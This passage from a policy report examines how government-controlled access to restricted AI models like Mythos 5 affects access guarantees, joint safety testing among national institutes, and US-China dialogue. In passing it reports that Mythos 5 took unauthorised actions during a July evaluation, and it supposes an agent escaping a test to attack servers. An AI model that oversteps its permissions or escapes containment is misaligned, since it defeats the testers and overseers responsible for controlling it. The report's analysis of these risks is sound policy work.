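A fallback doesn't give a government the best model, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want dependent states to negotiate standing guarantees of access, based on agreements for the supply of energy and military equipment. A guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they are imposed, exemptions for allies, and some remedy if the supplier breaks the agreement.

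Some dependent states have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. But withholding the machines would also hurt European customers who need the chips, so Washington might not believe a Dutch threat to do it. The United Arab Emirates got its framework for a large AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A government may therefore have to give up some freedom in its foreign policy to get a guarantee, even if the guarantee costs little money.

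### Testing the proposed rules on June and September

**Published criteria.** In his June letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. Published criteria would have made the decision easier to predict and challenge, but would not necessarily have changed it. Fable 5 would probably have passed a test of whether a bypass gave users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, because weaker models reproduced Amazon's results. But officials could have issued the same order under a test based on the strength of the model behind the safeguards.

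When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, a published rule that American testers go first would at least have let Britain ask how long those testers needed. Without one, people could only guess at Anthropic's reasons. The company did not link its decision to UK AISI's July findings about Mythos 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

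Governments should also publish criteria before a crisis, because trust is slow to return after one. Kerry recalls that after the Snowden leaks, the Obama administration declassified a large body of information and added safeguards for foreigners. Even so, the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

**Notice before withdrawal.** In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips contrasts the June order with chip controls, which are generally set out in advance so that companies can prepare. Anthropic had a new safeguard in place within 18 days, so a 30-day notice period might have avoided the shutdown. But the public would meanwhile have kept using a model that officials considered dangerous. A better rule would allow public access to be suspended immediately but require notice before approved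 defenders, whose identities Anthropic already knows, lose theirs.

Such a rule would not have helped Britain in September, because UK AISI had not yet received the models. It would have to cover changes to testing arrangements as well as access a government already has.

**Exemptions for allied defenders and testers.** Woodward and Rogoyski want laboratories to keep access open for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when they cut off everyone else. The June episode showed that this is practical, since Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American institutions. A list that included allies could have been ready beforehand. Such a list would have protected few foreign governments in June, but it would matter more now that ENISA and others have used Mythos 5.

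An exemption for testers would have addressed the September dispute if it also covered informal White House requests. Washington might accept a fixed delay, such as two weeks for American tests before British tests begin. The exemption still wouldn't require a developer to offer its model.

The United States could keep a restricted model to itself and tell allies about the flaws the model finds. Under this arrangement, allies would have kept everything they had learned before the June order, but new findings from Mythos 5 would have stopped because American users lost access too. In September, American testers could have sent Britain their results on Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI could not have checked them or tested the model with its own methods.

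A country with only a few security engineers might still find a list of flaws, delivered promptly, more useful than a model it lacks the staff to run. But it would have to hand over its own software's code and trust American agencies to report every serious flaw they found.

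## What selective access does to cooperation on AI safety

Governments study the dangers of AI together, and critics say that selective access damages this work. Chatham House argued on 2 July 2026, two days after the June controls ended, that shutting out foreign institutes and allies weakens the evidence and the "trusted cooperation needed to navigate a shared shock", such as a global financial crash.

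Spelled out, the argument needs four claims:

1. Governments can act together on a danger only if several of them can check the evidence for it.
2. To check the evidence about a model, they need access to the model.
3. Access to the most capable models now depends on the US government.
4. Governments without access will therefore discount American evidence or hold back their own cooperation.

Each of the first three claims is partly true. The last is the one that would damage cooperation, but there is little public evidence for it so far.

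### The network of institutes

The main forum for joint testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

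Members have published accounts of three joint exercises, in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

| Exercise | Subject | Named participants |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School mathematics, reading comprehension and languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore, with input from other members |
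| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea |
| July 2025 | AI agents that might leak data, commit fraud or hack | The same nine |

None of these exercises required a restricted model. The first used Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, and the hacking tests of July 2025 used two open-source models and public collections of exercises. The members mainly wanted to compare their methods.

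Membership does not appear to give an institute access to any unreleased model, so each has to make its own arrangements. UK AISI tells job applicants that its staff have "priority access to top models", but most members cannot promise this. The EU's AI Office works with the other institutes and took part in the 2025 hacking tests for the EU, but it still had no reported access to Mythos 5 when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received the model in September 2026.

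The United States helped lead the first exercise, but accounts of the next two do not name it as a participant. Selective access cannot be the reason, because both took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Joint testing with the Americans had already become less regular, at least within the network.

### What outsiders can check without the model

In the 2024 exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test. Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. When the teams compared their code and the model's output, they found that they had extracted the answers differently and had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

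On the reading test, the American result was almost ten percentage points higher than the British one. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions.

A government that receives only a final score cannot tell how much of it reflects the model and how much reflects the testers' choices. If Singapore had tested Llama alone, it might never have noticed the problem. But the institutes found the cause by sharing code and records, so a partner can check a good deal without running the model. Records also reveal broken tests. In July 2025, the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed.

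Records are much less useful when testers report that a model *cannot* do something. If American officials say a model has written a working exploit, they can share the exploit, and anyone with the target software can test it. But a sceptic who is told that the model failed to write one will want to try better instructions or a larger budget, which requires access to the model.

Outsiders are also least likely to get full records of hacking tests. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive cyber data and details of jailbreaks. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers might train models on the test questions. Allies could share this material in confidence, but a wider group of governments would have to accept some of the evidence without seeing it.

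### How far Washington controls access

Britain lost early access to some American models in September after a White House request, and reportedly regained it in October when the White House reversed its position. This supports the claim that access now depends on one government. RUSI adds that the terms of access matter as well as who has the power to grant it. The EU's AI Office can demand a model under a published law, whereas the American framework for early access relies on a classified threshold.

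On 23 July, about three weeks after the June controls ended, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It shows that the two governments could still test a model together and agree on the results. It is only weak evidence about access to American models, because Washington does not control Chinese models and anyone could download Kimi K3 four days after the assessment came out. The institutes also tested American models for comparison, but the assessment does not make clear which institute ran them.

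Countries without access have partly relied on Britain. After UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from the institute. She planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries may trust a British result more than an American one, since Britain doesn't own the model, and they lose that independent source when UK AISI loses access.

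### Whether allies have held back

Allies have signed more agreements with each other since April. UK AISI made one with Australia's institute on 25 May and issued a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls (UK AISI). The network met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance on how to evaluate models, which builds on an American document from NIST. Agreements among the other members could be partly a response to American unpredictability, so they don't show that allies still trust Washington. But the United States is still a member of the network, and the technical work has continued.

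On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI would transform attack and defence within months. CyberScoop reports that officials from the NSA and CISA signed the statement. The timing is striking because the June directive, then ten days old, still barred citizens of the other four countries from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The statement is good evidence that the quarrel did not stop ordinary cooperation among close allies. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because the Five Eyes have shared intelligence for decades and the statement cites no classified sources or test results that the four partners would have had to accept without checking. The agencies also expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite the developers' restrictions.

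Governments that lost access, or never had it, have mostly complained about dependence, as Macron and Australia's financial regulator did. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion in which speakers said that many members of the American-led Pax Silica group wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Governments that ask for reassurance still want to cooperate. None appears to have publicly rejected an American test result because it could not repeat the test.

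Restricting access may also protect trust between allies. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April and criminals had used it to shut down European hospitals, allies would have blamed both the company and Washington. Nobody can test this, but the closest precedent is the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which a stolen NSA exploit disrupted English hospitals. Britain and the United States still agreed in 2024 to test AI models together, so even serious harm does not necessarily end cooperation.

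This argument supports keeping a dangerous model from the public much more than keeping it from allied testers. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview when hardly anyone else could use it. A better argument against admitting more testers is that they can cause accidents. UK AISI had to tighten the security of its tests after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an evaluation in July. An institute that wants early access has to show that it can contain the model, which may be difficult for newer or smaller institutes.

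### The UN Global Dialogue in July

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after Anthropic made Fable 5 public again. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

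Chatham House had warned that global rules for AI could not succeed without the United States and its companies. The US government sent a working-level official, who talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. The European Union's statement called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. That is close to the first claim in the argument about trust, although the EU did not present it as a complaint about Mythos.

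The UN already has a scientific panel meant to supply such evidence. It has 40 members from all regions and presented its first annual report at the meeting. According to the report, governments need scientific evidence, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its work. But the panel's independence does not give it access to restricted models, and if it had to rely on developers' published results, it would be poorly placed to settle a dispute about such a model.

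Most governments at Geneva seem to have had more basic concerns than early access. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The recurring themes in CADE's account include computing power, skills, human rights and child protection, but not early access to restricted models. A country with no specialists could do little with Mythos even if Anthropic offered it for testing.

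Selective access is also not to blame for the rivalry around the UN talks, since China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, before Mythos existed. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined. The next UN session is due in New York in May 2027.

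### What Washington and Beijing can discuss without sharing models

China sought talks on AI despite being excluded from Mythos. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported in May that the exclusion had raised fears of attacks on Chinese software and financial systems. China proposed a formal dialogue on AI, led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister. By July it wanted technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026).

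Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks on AI. At their September summit they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the term is still "AI" in the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Otherwise the two statements are nearly identical.

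An incident channel can work without either side opening its models to the other. Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and starts attacking servers in Shanghai. Chinese engineers need to know which addresses the attack is coming from, what the agent is trying to do and whom to call. They can check the warning against their own network records without having the agent's weights. The main obstacle is that neither side has explained which incidents would qualify or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

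Governments can also share testing methods without sharing models. Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover these methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them is risky, because a good test of hacking ability also shows people how to get a model to hack. The two governments would probably have to start with general procedures and leave out the test exercises.

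In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to keep access to American models off the agenda. They favour regular exchanges between technical experts, with no concessions on either side. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each leader had his own reasons for that policy, so neither had to inspect the other's weapons before announcing it.

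Such modest talks would not be enough for an agreement to limit what models can do. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, the former US official who called for a more orderly approach in June, wants safety agreements that place some constraints on both countries. Each government would then have a reason to cheat and would want to check the other's best models. The United States would have an advantage because it can download most leading Chinese models, while Chinese testers cannot download Mythos. But neither country can inspect a model the other keeps secret.

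Both countries also need agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without them, the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process". The United States sent technical experts to a 2024 meeting in Geneva, while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade.

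### When an intelligence agency has the defensive model

If a state strengthens its defences with something that can also attack, other states may feel less safe and respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. It is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell which a state is preparing for. Models that can hack currently nearly meet both conditions, because they find flaws faster than people can repair them and do nearly the same work for a defender as for an attacker.

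Anthropic presents Project Glasswing as defensive, but the NSA has also used Mythos. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the agency use the model in operations against adversaries. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to doubt that Mythos is used only to repair software.

The official also has no way to check. Suppose the United States promises to report every flaw that its agencies find with Mythos in widely used software, and 90 patches appear over the following months. The agencies might have found 90 flaws and reported them all, or found 300 and kept 210 for spying. Complete records of how they used the model would help show which, but those records would include any flaws that nobody had patched yet, so Washington could not give them to Beijing even if it had kept its promise.

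Giving China access to Mythos would not resolve the security dilemma, which is mainly about what a model's users intend. Chinese testers could measure what the model can do before its release, but they would not learn what the NSA does with it. Likewise, CAISI can download and test Kimi K3, but it cannot see how Chinese intelligence services use it.

Patches still offer some reassurance. When an American agency reports a flaw in Linux, it gives up the chance to exploit that flaw, and Chinese servers can install the same fix. A government that wanted to reassure others could report flaws quickly, including those in foreign products. Unlike a promise, this would take hacking opportunities away from its own spies, though it would not prove that the government had reported every flaw it knew about.

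### Documented and predicted effects

The lack of public examples is only moderate evidence that cooperation has survived. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just eight months ago, and a government that had stopped sharing its findings with Washington would probably not say so publicly. The table lists the evidence that would strengthen or weaken each prediction.

| Effect | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence to look for |
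|---|---|---|
| Allied testers lose early access to some models | Documented in September, reportedly reversed in October | Whether UK AISI tests the next restricted models before release |
| Allies seek assurances that access will continue | Documented | Written guarantees, or refusals to give them |
| Governments discount American test results | Predicted | A government that rejects a result because it could not repeat the test |
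| Allies withhold their own findings from Washington | Predicted | Fewer joint assessments, or American absence from the network's next exercise |
| Rivals distrust claims that a model is defensive | Documented as a Chinese concern | A change in China's cyber policy that officials attribute to Mythos |
| Distrust over access blocks talks between rivals | Predicted, and the 2026 talks point the other way | A cancelled meeting or an unused incident channel |
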